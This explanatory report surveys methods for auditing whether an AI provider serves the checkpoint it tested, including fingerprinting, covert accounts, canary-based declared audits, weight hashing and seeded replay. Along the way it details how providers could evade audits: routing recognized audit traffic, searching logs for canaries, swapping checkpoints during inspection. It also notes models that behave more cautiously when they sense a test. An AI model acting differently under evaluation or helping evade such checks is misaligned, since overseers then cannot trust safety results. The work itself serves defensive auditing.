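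Across 16 endpoints, KBF detected all 155 full replacements by a model in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the claimed model against itself, or in 30 checks with different system prompts, temperatures and added documents. Gao and colleagues' equality test wrongly rejected the claimed model in 29 of those 30 checks. One KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

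Partial replacement was harder to detect. Fang and colleagues simulated it for eight pairs of models. They grouped the questions into batches of up to ten, with one model answering each batch, and sent every batch twice. The method detected the replacement 95% of the time once the substitute's share was large enough. Depending on the pair, this took a share of 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes and 22% to 55% for substitutes of the same class.

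Fang and colleagues also report that IRIS raised four false alarms in 16 checks, far more than expected from its published rate of 1.7%. They were testing IRIS as a rival to their own method and had to adapt it to their setup, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on IRIS's published false alarm rate in a new setting.

KBF does not require access to a model's weights, and Fang and colleagues tested it on Claude, GPT and Gemini models. To use it on a developer's own service, an evaluator would have to prepare the questions with the tested checkpoint before release. KBF might still miss changes made late in training, because models learn most of their facts in pre-training, so two checkpoints with the same base model may well make the same mistakes. In the experiments, KBF detected all 12 replacements within a model family, but these involved separately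 released models, such as GPT-4.1 mini in place of GPT-5.4.

### How far to trust text-only audits

Cai and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They tested existing methods against quantized copies, random mixing of the original model with a substitute, and providers that recognize benchmark questions. Text classifiers trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantized copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name also usually failed. The equality test by Gao and colleagues needed many requests and became less likely to detect a substitute as the share of requests it answered shrank.

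In an early version of the paper, Cai and colleagues treated log probabilities as stronger evidence, but available only where a provider reports them. In the latest version, they conclude that ordinary variation in production systems causes methods based on log probabilities to fail too. They call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend secure hardware instead.

Chauvin and colleagues track log probabilities by averaging them over several requests, which removes random variation but not a constant difference between two kinds of hardware. An auditor can therefore use log probabilities to detect that an endpoint has changed, but not to prove that it runs particular weights when the hardware is unknown.

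"Fundamentally unreliable" fairly describes audits that have to find a nearly identical checkpoint, a small replaced share or a router that recognizes the questions. When a developer controls both models, these situations are also more likely than crude substitutions. The phrase is too strong for crude substitutions, since KBF detected all 155 of its full replacements.

### Accounts that don't lead back to the auditor

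An auditor can make selective routing harder by using accounts that the provider can't connect with the audit. The firm Artificial Analysis calls this its "mystery shopper policy". In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, co-founder Micah Hill-Smith explained that developers sometimes give the firm private access to a model that may not be the one they serve to the public. The firm therefore also runs its capability and speed tests through accounts registered outside its own web domain. It tells developers that it does this, and Hill-Smith said none had objected, because they all want to believe that their competitors can't manipulate the results either.

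This comes close to the check that a secret model requires, because it compares the privately tested model's scores with the public endpoint's. But comparing scores has the weaknesses of any repeated benchmark. The firm aims for a margin of error of at most one point either way on its main index, so a difference of less than about 1.4 points between two such results could be chance. A slightly different checkpoint could easily stay within that range.

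Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* also includes integrity terms for providers. Providers must not use accounts, network addresses or traffic patterns to identify the firm's traffic and serve it differently. They must give the firm the same model and quantization that the public gets under the same name, and confirm the version and precision on request. If the firm reasonably suspects a violation, it may withhold results, suspend the provider from its leaderboards or disclose the matter publicly, though these penalties work only on companies that want to be listed.

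To check compliance, Artificial Analysis sends identical prompts from its main account and from independent ones and investigates any material differences in the results. This can reveal routing by account, but it would miss routing based only on the prompts, which would treat all the accounts alike. A provider could also learn from the published methodology that the speed benchmark runs every six hours from one Google data center region, and what temperature and length limits it usually uses.

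The type of account can matter even if nobody is trying to fool an auditor. Fang and colleagues examined seven resellers that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version differed significantly from the official model at five resellers, while the more expensive version differed significantly at only one. An auditor who buys only the more expensive version could therefore miss what many customers get.

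Using several accounts also helps if a provider assigns whole accounts to a substitute, as a developer might when testing a new checkpoint on some of its users. An auditor with one account would then get the substitute on every request or on none. In the coin-flip example, suppose 10% of accounts get the substitute. An auditor who sends about 90 requests from each of 20 accounts, 1,800 in all, has roughly an 80% chance of catching it, using a stricter threshold per account to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. If the provider instead replaced 10% of requests at random, the auditor would need 4,900 requests for the same chance.

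Each account needs its own payment details and a plausible pattern of use. The approach fails if the developer verifies customers' identities or sells the model only to organizations it has approved. It also works poorly for safety audits, because a new account that asks many harmful questions looks like it belongs to someone misusing the model, and the developer may suspend it.

### Prompts from real use and fresh questions

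An anonymous account doesn't help much if the prompts look like a test. The cheapest methods tend to send the strangest prompts, such as the single letter "x" every hour or the same request for a random digit 50 times. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this by sending real user questions from WildChat, each only once.

An audit that uses ordinary prompts needs more answers, because nobody has selected the prompts to bring out differences between models. The rank-based test needed 10,000 reference answers per audit and still had little power to detect 8-bit copies. WildChat is also public, so a provider could add all of its conversations to a list of prompts to answer honestly. An auditor who expects deliberate evasion needs ordinary prompts that are private.

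Rewording audit questions offers some protection against a provider recognizing them. Fang and colleagues had a cheap model rewrite their questions in more natural language and check that the meaning had not changed. The audit still detected every substitution they tried, without false alarms. But a provider can compare questions by meaning as well as wording, as Cai and colleagues warned about benchmarks.

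Fresh questions are the main defense against stored answers, since a provider cannot have saved an answer to a question it has never seen. But they don't prevent selective routing. Wu and colleagues note that the provider can inspect a new question when it arrives and may recognize what kind it is.

Fang and colleagues produced 3,696 new questions for six models for $7.07, so new questions cost very little while the claimed model is available. If the checkpoint is secret, the evaluator has to prepare all the questions before release. Twelve monthly audits, each with 300 unused questions, would take 3,600. KBF kept between 105 and 681 questions per model in its main experiment, so the evaluator would have to search many more subjects, again on separate hardware that the developer can't observe.

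If a provider withholds log probabilities, the auditor can use tests that need only text, such as those based on border inputs. These tests are still cheap, but border inputs are hard to find on some endpoints and look nothing like ordinary use. A covert auditor also can't ask the provider for undisclosed settings without revealing the audit.

### Timing and donated logs

Even natural prompts can attract attention if they arrive in a burst or at regular intervals. If the auditor spread the 1,800 requests in the 20-account example over 30 days, each account would send three a day. The times should vary and include busy hours, when a provider has most reason to divert requests to a smaller model. A longer audit delays the result, and the developer may change the model before it ends. If the change happens halfway through, half of the answers come from each version, and a complete replacement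 gives the same test result as a 50% mix.

Customers could also donate records of their own conversations. The provider would have answered these requests before any auditor selected them, so a router could not have identified them as part of an audit. The records would suit the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint.

To check donated conversations, an auditor has to compare their answers with the claimed model's answers to the same prompts. Evaluators can't predict what users will ask, so if the weights are secret, someone has to keep the tested checkpoint running after release. The auditor also needs the whole conversation and the settings, including any system prompt or stored information about the user, which the provider might not show even to the user. Conversations often contain private material, and the people who donate them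 may not be typical customers. A donor could also edit an answer to make the provider look dishonest, so the auditor would need a way to authenticate the records.

### When the model suspects a test

Even without a router, a model can behave differently when it is tested. Some recent models write in their reasoning that a request looks like an evaluation, and they may then behave more cautiously. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes the model's answers to test questions a poor guide to its answers in ordinary use, even though the developer has not substituted anything.

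Suppose a public model refuses 99% of harmful requests in the wording of a well-known benchmark, and 90% of similar requests in casual language. The provider might be routing the benchmark questions to a safer checkpoint, but a single model would give the same result if it recognized the benchmark or simply handled its wording better.

An auditor can partly separate these explanations by varying the account and the wording independently. A model receives only text, while a router can also use the account, the payment details and the network address. If identical prompts sent from a known account and an anonymous one get different answers, the provider is treating the accounts differently, perhaps through routing or a different system prompt. If the answers differ only with the wording, either explanation remains possible. If the weights are open, the auditor can then try both wordings on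 a private copy. Otherwise, an evaluator has to record the tested checkpoint's answers to both wordings before release.

Evaluation awareness is less of a problem when the auditor only wants to know whether two checkpoints are the same. The tested and public models receive the same prompts, so if they are the same model, they should be equally likely to treat a prompt as a test. The system prompt and other context must also match, since a customer-service system prompt, for example, could make a question look more like real use. If the auditor instead compares the tested model's recorded answers to benchmark questions with the public model's answers to casual questions, a difference caused by evaluation awareness could be mistaken for a change in the weights.

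The confusion is more serious for safety claims. A developer may have tested exactly the checkpoint it released and still have results that make the model look safer than it is for users. Even a perfect identity check would not reveal this. Anonymous accounts don't help either, because the model's input doesn't include the account owner's identity. Realistic prompts can help, both when a model behaves differently on prompts that look like tests and when a router sends such prompts to a different model, but realistic harmful requests are hard to write in large numbers. Donated conversations avoid that difficulty, but they contain few of the rare requests that dangerous-capability tests cover.

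## Declared audits that hide which questions count

In 2025 Reuters described, from internal documents, how Meta had dealt with a surge in scam ads in Japan. Japanese regulators were checking on the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. According to Interaksyon's republished version of the article, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most. They then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. After a few months they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the advertiser checks that Meta had feared. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

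Meta replied that this wasn't misleading, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from its platforms. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, but it doesn't address the scam ads that no regulator's search would have found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use this case as an example of what a company can do when it knows the auditor's questions. The example is mild because Meta's users did see fewer scams. A company that answers questions with an AI model could give the auditor better answers without changing anything for its users.

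An auditor can't always work undercover. Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, and a developer may suspend an anonymous account that sends hundreds of harmful requests. In a declared audit, the developer knows it is being audited and has to cooperate. The auditor loses the element of surprise but can impose a procedure that keeps the developer from learning which questions count.

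### Manipulation-proof auditing

The theory of declared audits comes from fairness checks on classifiers, programs that answer yes or no to each case, such as whether to approve a loan. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates:

*μ*(*h*) = P(*h*(*x*) = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*h*(*x*) = 1 | *A* = 0).

Here *h* is the classifier, *x* is an applicant, *h*(*x*) = 1 means approval, and *A* is the applicant's group. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10.

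An auditor can estimate the gap in approval rates between groups from a random sample of applicants. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, point out that the company can then switch to any other model that gives the same answers on the sample. If the auditor asked about 100 of a group's 200 members, the company could still change its decisions on the other 100, moving the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. Similarly, a developer could test one checkpoint and release another that answers differently on questions outside the audit.

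Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if no such switch can make its result badly wrong. Before the audit, the company declares a class of models, *H*, such as all linear classifiers, and promises to use only models from that class. The auditor then chooses questions and produces an estimate *μ̂* such that

|*μ*(*h*) − *μ̂*| ≤ *ε*

for every model *h* in *H* that agrees with all the answers received, where *ε* is the error the auditor will tolerate.

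The declared class can greatly reduce the number of questions an auditor needs. Suppose a lender declares that it approves everyone above some income, and 1,000 applicants have different incomes. The auditor asks about the applicant in the middle, then about the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. After ten questions the auditor knows where the cut-off falls, and so the decision on all 1,000 applicants. The lender can't change any of these decisions without contradicting an earlier answer or leaving the declared class. For linear classifiers with *d* features, under favorable conditions, the number of questions needed to reach an error of *ε* grows with *d* log(1/*ε*), compared with 1/*ε*² for random sampling. With ten features and an error of 0.01, that is about 46 questions instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

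The advantage disappears if the class is very flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a class that contains every possible assignment of yes and no to the applicants. An answer about one applicant then gives no information about any other. If the auditor has asked about a share *s*₁ of one group and *s*₀ of the other, the gaps of the models that still fit the answers can differ by as much as

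2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₀).

After an audit of 10% of each group, this spread is 1.8 out of a maximum of 2, since the gap lies between −1 and 1. The formula depends only on how many people the auditor asked about in each group, so choosing the questions cleverly works no better than choosing them at random. The auditor is in the same position if the company declares nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues measured the spread on three datasets, using audits that covered 10% of the data. The spread was very low for linear models and simple neural networks on the two larger datasets, but close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of the three datasets. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to send questions and read answers.

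Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can always get away with. If the auditor can check *B* people, the company can increase the gap by at least

(*N* − *B*)/*s*_max,

where *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, and *s*_max is the size of the larger group. Take two groups of 500, with half of each approved, so that the gap is zero. To widen it, the company can approve the 250 people it rejected in one group and reject the 250 it approved in the other, so *N* is 500. Even if the auditor checks the best possible 100 people, the company can still widen the gap to 400/500, or 0.8. The auditor would have to check 500 people, half of everyone, to rule this out completely. The bound assumes that the company can produce any pattern of decisions it likes. In experiments with ordinary models, the damage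 was smaller.

A language model is flexible enough that its developer can train it to give chosen answers to thousands of chosen questions. The developer could also put a program in front of it that looks the answers up. Therefore, even if the developer declared the architecture or the number of weights, an auditor would learn almost nothing about the answers to questions outside the audit. The declaration would have to narrow the possible models to a single set of weights, and the developer would have to show, for example with a zero-knowledge proof or secure hardware, that those weights produced the answers.

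### What the auditor knows and the company doesn't

Yan and Zhang assume that the company answers truthfully during the audit and cheats afterward. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that gives the auditor one set of answers and its users another at the same time. An auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether the model is fair or the company has altered an unfair model's answers to look fair. The auditor also needs some idea of what honest answers would look like, called a prior.

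The auditor now checks whether the answers are fair and whether they are plausible under the prior. A company that knows the prior can always pass if at least one set of answers is both fair and plausible, because it can find such a set and send it. Even a good public dataset is therefore useless as a prior.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor keep a private collection of cases with known correct answers. The auditor counts how often the company's answers disagree with these and calls the company dishonest if the count is too high. But honest models also make mistakes. In their experiments, honest models disagreed with the correct answers in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the task. If the auditor tolerates 20% and the company's real model is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, the company can falsify at least 100 answers without exceeding the limit.

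The company could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, both on employment data from the US census and on photographs of celebrities. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the amount the company could hide fell to zero for only one of four combinations of task and model, where the task was to recognize whether a person in a photograph is smiling. That task is easy, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit.

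The best prior would be a set of answers the company gave before it started to manipulate anything. Getting these answers is quite realistic for a language model with a public endpoint, because the auditor can pay for them like any other customer, although Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call such a prior ideal but unrealistic.

### Two changed answers and twenty canaries

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues begin by working out how few answers a company has to falsify if it knows the audit questions. Suppose the auditor accepts a gap of up to *ε* and the model's true gap on the audit set is *d*. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group, so the company needs at least

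*m* = (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*_min

changes, rounded up, where *n*_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. With 400 questions, 200 from each group, one change moves the gap by 0.005. Hiding an excess of 0.01 therefore takes two changed answers. If the smaller group has only 40 of the 400 questions, one is enough.

To catch such changes, the auditor can include canaries, questions whose true answers the auditor already knows and which the company can't tell from the others. If the company changes *m* of *n* answers and there are *k* canaries, the chance that it changes at least one canary is about

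P(detected) = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

The factor *q* is the probability that a canary goes unrecognized. If *q* is zero, the company leaves all the canaries alone and the auditor never catches it. These are the chances of detection for 400 questions when *q* is 1:

| Changed answers | 5 canaries | 20 canaries | 50 canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 40 | 41% | 88% | 99.5% |

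Canaries work well when the company changes forty answers but poorly when it changes only two. To catch two changes 95% of the time, the auditor would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 questions, and would then have little reason to ask the company. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues therefore try to make the company change more answers.

### Reading answers without revealing which ones

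In one protocol, the company answers a long list of candidate questions, and the auditor reads only some of the answers, without the company learning which ones. This relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry it is. The simplest way to do that is to download the whole database, but a company may not want to hand over thousands of its model's answers.

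The audit goes like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a numbered list of candidate questions.
2. The company answers every question and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short value calculated from the table, which binds the company to those answers without revealing them.
3. To read answer number 3, the auditor writes a list of zeros with a single one in third place and encrypts each number separately. The encryption includes fresh randomness, so an encrypted one looks no different from an encrypted zero.
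4. The company multiplies each encrypted number by the corresponding answer and adds up the results. The encryption scheme allows it to do this without decrypting anything.
5. The auditor decrypts the total, which is the answer to question 3.

If the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor's hidden list is 0, 0, 1, 0, the total is 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. The company has to include every answer in the calculation because it doesn't know which ones the auditor wants.

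In practice the table is a grid and the auditor's list selects a column, which keeps the messages short. The protocol builds on a fast scheme from *One Server for the Price of Two* (Henzinger, Hong and colleagues, 2023), in which the company does most of the computing before the first question arrives. *VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) added a check that every reply comes from the same fixed table, even if a dishonest company calculated the digest. In tests by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, reading one entry took about 0.12 seconds from a 1 GiB table and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB table.

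Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues write that the auditor learns nothing beyond the answers in the audit set. But ordinary private information retrieval protects only the reader, so a company that wants to keep its other answers secret needs a stronger version. Keeping the auditor's questions secret matters less once the digest has fixed the table. If the auditor chose questions at random after receiving the digest, the company could not tailor its answers to them, even if the auditor requested them openly. The added benefit of private retrieval is that the auditor can reuse the same questions and canaries the next year.

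### How many answers the company has to change

If the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to make the whole table look fair. A random selection may also look less fair than the table it came from, so the company needs a safety margin. Theorem 1 in the paper puts a number on this. Let *d_C* be the model's true gap on the candidate list, *N*_min the size of the smaller group on that list, and *n*_min its size in the random selection that the auditor reads. To pass with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it is enough for the company to change

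*m* = (|*d_C*| − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*_min)) × *N*_min

answers, rounded up.

Suppose a balanced list has 2,000 questions, the auditor reads 200 from each group, and the company wants a 95% chance of passing. The square root is then about 0.21. To hide an excess of 0.01, the company changes (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 answers, instead of two. That is 11% of the list, and 20 canaries would catch the changes about 90% of the time.

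Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues describe this as the number of changes that their protocol forces on the company, but the theorem shows only that this many changes are enough. A company willing to take a risk could make just ten changes. That would reduce the gap on the whole list to exactly *ε* and give the company roughly an even chance of passing. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the canaries would catch it no more often than before. Because the selection is hidden, the company can no longer be certain of passing, and it needs the extra changes only if it wants that certainty back.

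The experiments are also less impressive than they first appear. Using data about credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech, the researchers simulated a company that wanted to hide half of its gap in seven settings. With 50 canaries, hiding the audit questions raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% in the best case, and from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the list. In all seven settings, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so the theorem's target was below zero, which no company could have reached. The researchers instead assumed that the company would remove its whole gap. That takes twice as many changes per question as removing half, which accounts for the near doubling of the detection rate in most of the settings.

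### From classifiers to a language model's identity

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues tested their protocol only on classifiers that always give the same answer for the same person. Their auditor checks whether a model is fair, not which model it is.

The retrieval method is easy to apply to language models. The auditor doesn't need the weights, so the protocol suits a developer that keeps them secret. The table can hold text instead of yes or no, including many answers to the same prompt. A 128 MiB table has room for about 130,000 answers of 1,000 characters. The researchers needed 0.03 seconds to read an entry from a table of that size, although a long answer might take several reads. With the original scheme, the auditor would have to store over 1 GiB to use an 8 GiB table. Rathee, Lee and Popa (2025) reduced this to 512 KiB in *Verifiable PIR with Small Client Storage*.

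The canary formula needs adjusting for language models because it assumes that a single wrong canary proves manipulation, and a language model's answers vary by chance. Suppose the auditor uses short factual questions on which the claimed model gives a different answer from before 5% of the time. With 20 canaries, an honest developer would have at least one mismatch in 64% of audits. To keep the false alarm rate below 5%, the auditor has to require at least four mismatches. Suppose the developer then answers a tenth of the list with another model, which disagrees with the recorded answers half the time. The auditor has about a 12% chance of detecting this, compared with 88% for the forty changed answers in the table. If the other model answers the whole list, the chance is 99.9%.

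The auditor also has no correct label to check against. Nobody outside the developer can work out what a particular checkpoint would say when asked to name a smell, so the auditor can only rely on answers recorded before release and answers from the public endpoint. In other audits, an auditor can find out from public records whether a borrower repaid a loan, or pay people to judge whether a post is hateful.

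The most serious problem is that a developer can pass without falsifying anything. Theorem 1 counts changed answers because a canary might expose each one. But a developer that tested one checkpoint and serves another can temporarily load the tested one and have it answer the entire list. Every answer in the table is then genuine and matches any record from before the release, so it doesn't matter which answers the auditor reads or whether the developer knows which ones they are. The auditor learns that the developer still has the tested checkpoint, but not which checkpoint the public is using.

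### Canaries from the public endpoint

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues mention in passing that an auditor can get the true answers to canaries from the company's own public service. In a fairness audit this is one option among several. In an identity audit it is what connects the table to the public model. The audit could run as follows:

1. Before announcing the audit, the auditor sends a few hundred prompts to the public endpoint through accounts that don't lead back to it, and records the answers, dates and settings.
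2. The auditor places these prompts on a much longer list of similar ones.
3. The developer has to answer the whole list with the model and settings that the public had on those dates, and sends the digest.
4. The auditor privately reads the table's answers to the canaries and compares them with the recorded public answers.
5. The auditor also reads a random selection of the other answers, and compares them with a record from before the release or scores them as a benchmark.

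A developer that serves a substitute must now choose which model's answers to put in the table. If it uses the tested checkpoint's answers, they won't match the public ones in step 4. If it uses the substitute's, the table will describe the model that customers get, and step 5 may show that this isn't the tested one.

The developer can evade the audit by finding the canaries. It has the complete list of prompts and logs of what customers asked, so it can search the logs for every prompt on the list, then use the substitute to answer the ones it finds and the tested checkpoint to answer the rest. Private retrieval doesn't prevent this, because it hides which answers the auditor reads but not which prompts somebody has already sent.

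Using more canaries helps if the developer finds only some of them. Suppose the auditor has 200, with the same mismatch rates as before, and raises an alarm at 16 mismatches, which an honest developer would reach about 4% of the time. If the developer finds 180 of the canaries and answers them with the public model, the remaining 20 still bring the chance of an alarm to about 83%. But the developer could instead copy the stored public answers to those 180 prompts word for word. Those prompts would then produce no mismatches, and the chance of an alarm would drop below 1%. The auditor would also have to look for suspiciously perfect agreement.

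Collecting the canaries after the developer has sent its digest would make the log search useless, but by then the developer knows the list and can route any listed prompt that arrives at the public endpoint to the tested checkpoint. Rewording the prompts makes both the search and the rerouting harder but does not rule them out. It might be better to build the whole list from prompts that customers really sent and agreed to donate. The log search would then find nearly all of them, and the developer could not tell which ones the auditor also has answers to. More radically, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest having the model work on encrypted questions, so that the developer never sees them. They consider this too slow and restrictive for now. Even with encryption, the developer could load the tested checkpoint for the encrypted service and keep the substitute for everyone else.

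An auditor with a good record from before the release could compare it directly with the covertly collected answers and skip the declared audit. The declared audit is useful when no such record exists, or when the test is too large or too conspicuous to run in secret. For example, a regulator might require answers to thousands of harmful requests and use canaries to check that the public model gave them. The canaries would have to include harmful requests too, despite the risk of suspension. Otherwise, the developer could answer the harmful requests with a safer checkpoint and everything else with the public one.

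Closely related checkpoints remain hard to tell apart. If a slightly retrained model raised the mismatch rate from 5% to 7%, the auditor would need about 820 canaries to detect the change 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Requiring many answers to each prompt, or log probabilities, would make the comparison more sensitive. A regulator can demand both from the developer, but the covertly collected half of the comparison is limited to what the public endpoint returns.

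## Commitments, recomputation and proof of which weights ran

Comparing answers can't reliably distinguish neighboring checkpoints, and a developer that controls both has many ways to show an auditor the right one. If the developer cooperates, an auditor can instead collect evidence about the weights themselves, without having to hide the audit. This evidence could be a hash of the weights, a replay of past answers on a trusted copy, a signed statement from secure hardware (which Cai and colleagues recommend) or a cryptographic proof.

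### Hashing the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore publish a hash of its secret weights as a commitment. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but the developer can't later pass off other weights as the ones it hashed.

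The check has three steps:

1. Before testing starts, the developer publishes the hash of the checkpoint.
2. An independent tester hashes the weights that the tests run on and confirms that the value matches.
3. After the release, an inspector hashes the weights on the public servers and compares the result with the published value.

If the hashes agree, the inspected file is the tested one, bit for bit. Even two checkpoints a single training step apart have different hashes, so this check has no trouble with the late changes that defeat most fingerprints. It still leaves several things open:

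- The file may not answer anyone's requests. The developer could keep the tested checkpoint on disk and load another one into the memory of its GPUs, or show the inspector servers that handle only part of the traffic.
- Other components can change the answers. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, the router or a steering vector, so the developer would have to commit to these as well.
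- The hash may belong to a checkpoint that nobody tested, if no independent tester carried out the second step.
- The developer's software could report the expected hash without reading the weights. The inspector therefore has to run a trusted program on the machine or read its storage directly.

A mismatch doesn't prove a substitution either. A hash doesn't measure how similar two files are, so a harmless change of file format produces a mismatch just as an unrelated model would. Serving software often splits, rearranges or quantizes the weights, so the developer and inspector need to agree on a standard order and format for hashing. If the developer converts the weights before serving them, the inspector can run the same conversion on the committed file and hash the output.

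A Merkle tree lets an inspector check some of a model's weights without seeing the rest. The developer cuts the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. For four pieces with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄)). To check the third piece against the root, the inspector needs only that piece, *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). With a million pieces, 20 extra hashes are enough. Ordinary training changes nearly all of a model's weights, so checking a handful of random pieces would reveal a retrained checkpoint. If the developer had edited only 1% of the pieces, the inspector would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an edited one.

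### Replaying answers under a shared seed

A hash identifies a file, and replaying a past request can connect that file to the answers people received. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the request and checks whether it produces the same text. Random sampling normally prevents this check, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this variation by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed.

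Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how much serving software picks tokens. The software adds random noise to each token's raw score and chooses the token with the highest total:

total_*i* = *ℓ_i* + *T* × *g_i*.

Here *ℓ_i* is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and *g_i* is noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Each token has the highest total with exactly the probability that the model gives it. The noise is generated from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. A verifier with the same scores must then get the same token.

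Because of rounding, the scores are never quite the same. Suppose the verifier's totals are 4.20 for "blue" and 4.19 for "teal". On the provider's server, a rounding difference of 0.02 could put "teal" ahead. The verifier therefore measures the margin, which is the highest total minus the total of the token that the provider returned. For "teal" the margin is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If the provider had returned "red", with a total of 1.20, the margin would be 3, which is too large for a rounding difference of that size. The verifier caps extreme margins, averages the margins over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

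Replaying an answer is faster than generating it, often by a factor of three to five, because the verifier already has the whole answer and the model can process all of its tokens in parallel.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. In honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, the table shows how often a batch of tokens from an altered service looked more suspicious than an honest batch. Random guessing would score 50%.

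| Change to the service | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored attention data quantized to 8 bits | 83.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 52.8% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

The method also detected copies with 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues mostly failed to do. Small changes are hard to detect because over 95% of the tokens often still match, so the evidence has to come from the rest.

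The tolerance for numerical noise is the weak point. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B in a different software library, its average margin was 0.06, slightly higher than the 4-bit copy's 0.05. They left those runs out of their main results and argue that users must decide how much variation to accept. A developer that runs its own service could avoid the problem by telling the verifier exactly which software and hardware it uses. When both sides used the same setup, even the smallest changes tested became detectable within a few thousand tokens.

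At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise to reproduce, so anyone with the weights can replay an answer without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues replayed answers from five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. The answers from Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with the precision those companies advertised. Those from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older version of the format that wraps each message, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest host could pass such a check by using the real model only for requests at temperature 0.

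### What a replay requires when the weights are secret

Karvonen and colleagues state that outsiders cannot use their methods on models with secret weights. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a service that keeps its weights secret lacks three things needed for a replay: the weights, the full text the model received (including any hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning) and the sampling seed.

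The developer could give a trusted inspector a copy of the weights, along with the seeds and hidden text for a sample of past requests. The inspector would check the weights against the published hash and replay the requests. Customers should supply the original answers, because a developer that chose the sample could generate suitable answers with the tested checkpoint. If the replayed answers match, those customers received what the committed weights would have produced. The developer should also be unable to pick a seed after seeing the answer, since it could search for one that reproduces a very short answer.

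Without seeds, the inspector can still measure how unlikely each answer is under the trusted copy, but this test needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect quantization and some other changes. It is also easier to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized copy until its answers were, on average, as unlikely as the original's, the test did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

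Nobody has tried Token-DiFR on a near-final checkpoint and its released successor. It is sensitive to 8-bit quantization, which is a good sign because a round of late training may well change more tokens than quantization does.

### Activation fingerprints

Tokens contain little information about the computation behind them. For stronger evidence, the provider can record some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, and the verifier can recompute them. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the thousands of activations at one position into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix *P* that both sides know. The verifier then measures the distance between the provider's numbers and its own:

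*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖,

where *a* is the provider's list of activations and *â* is the verifier's. Two tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from the original 99.97% of the time. No seed is necessary.

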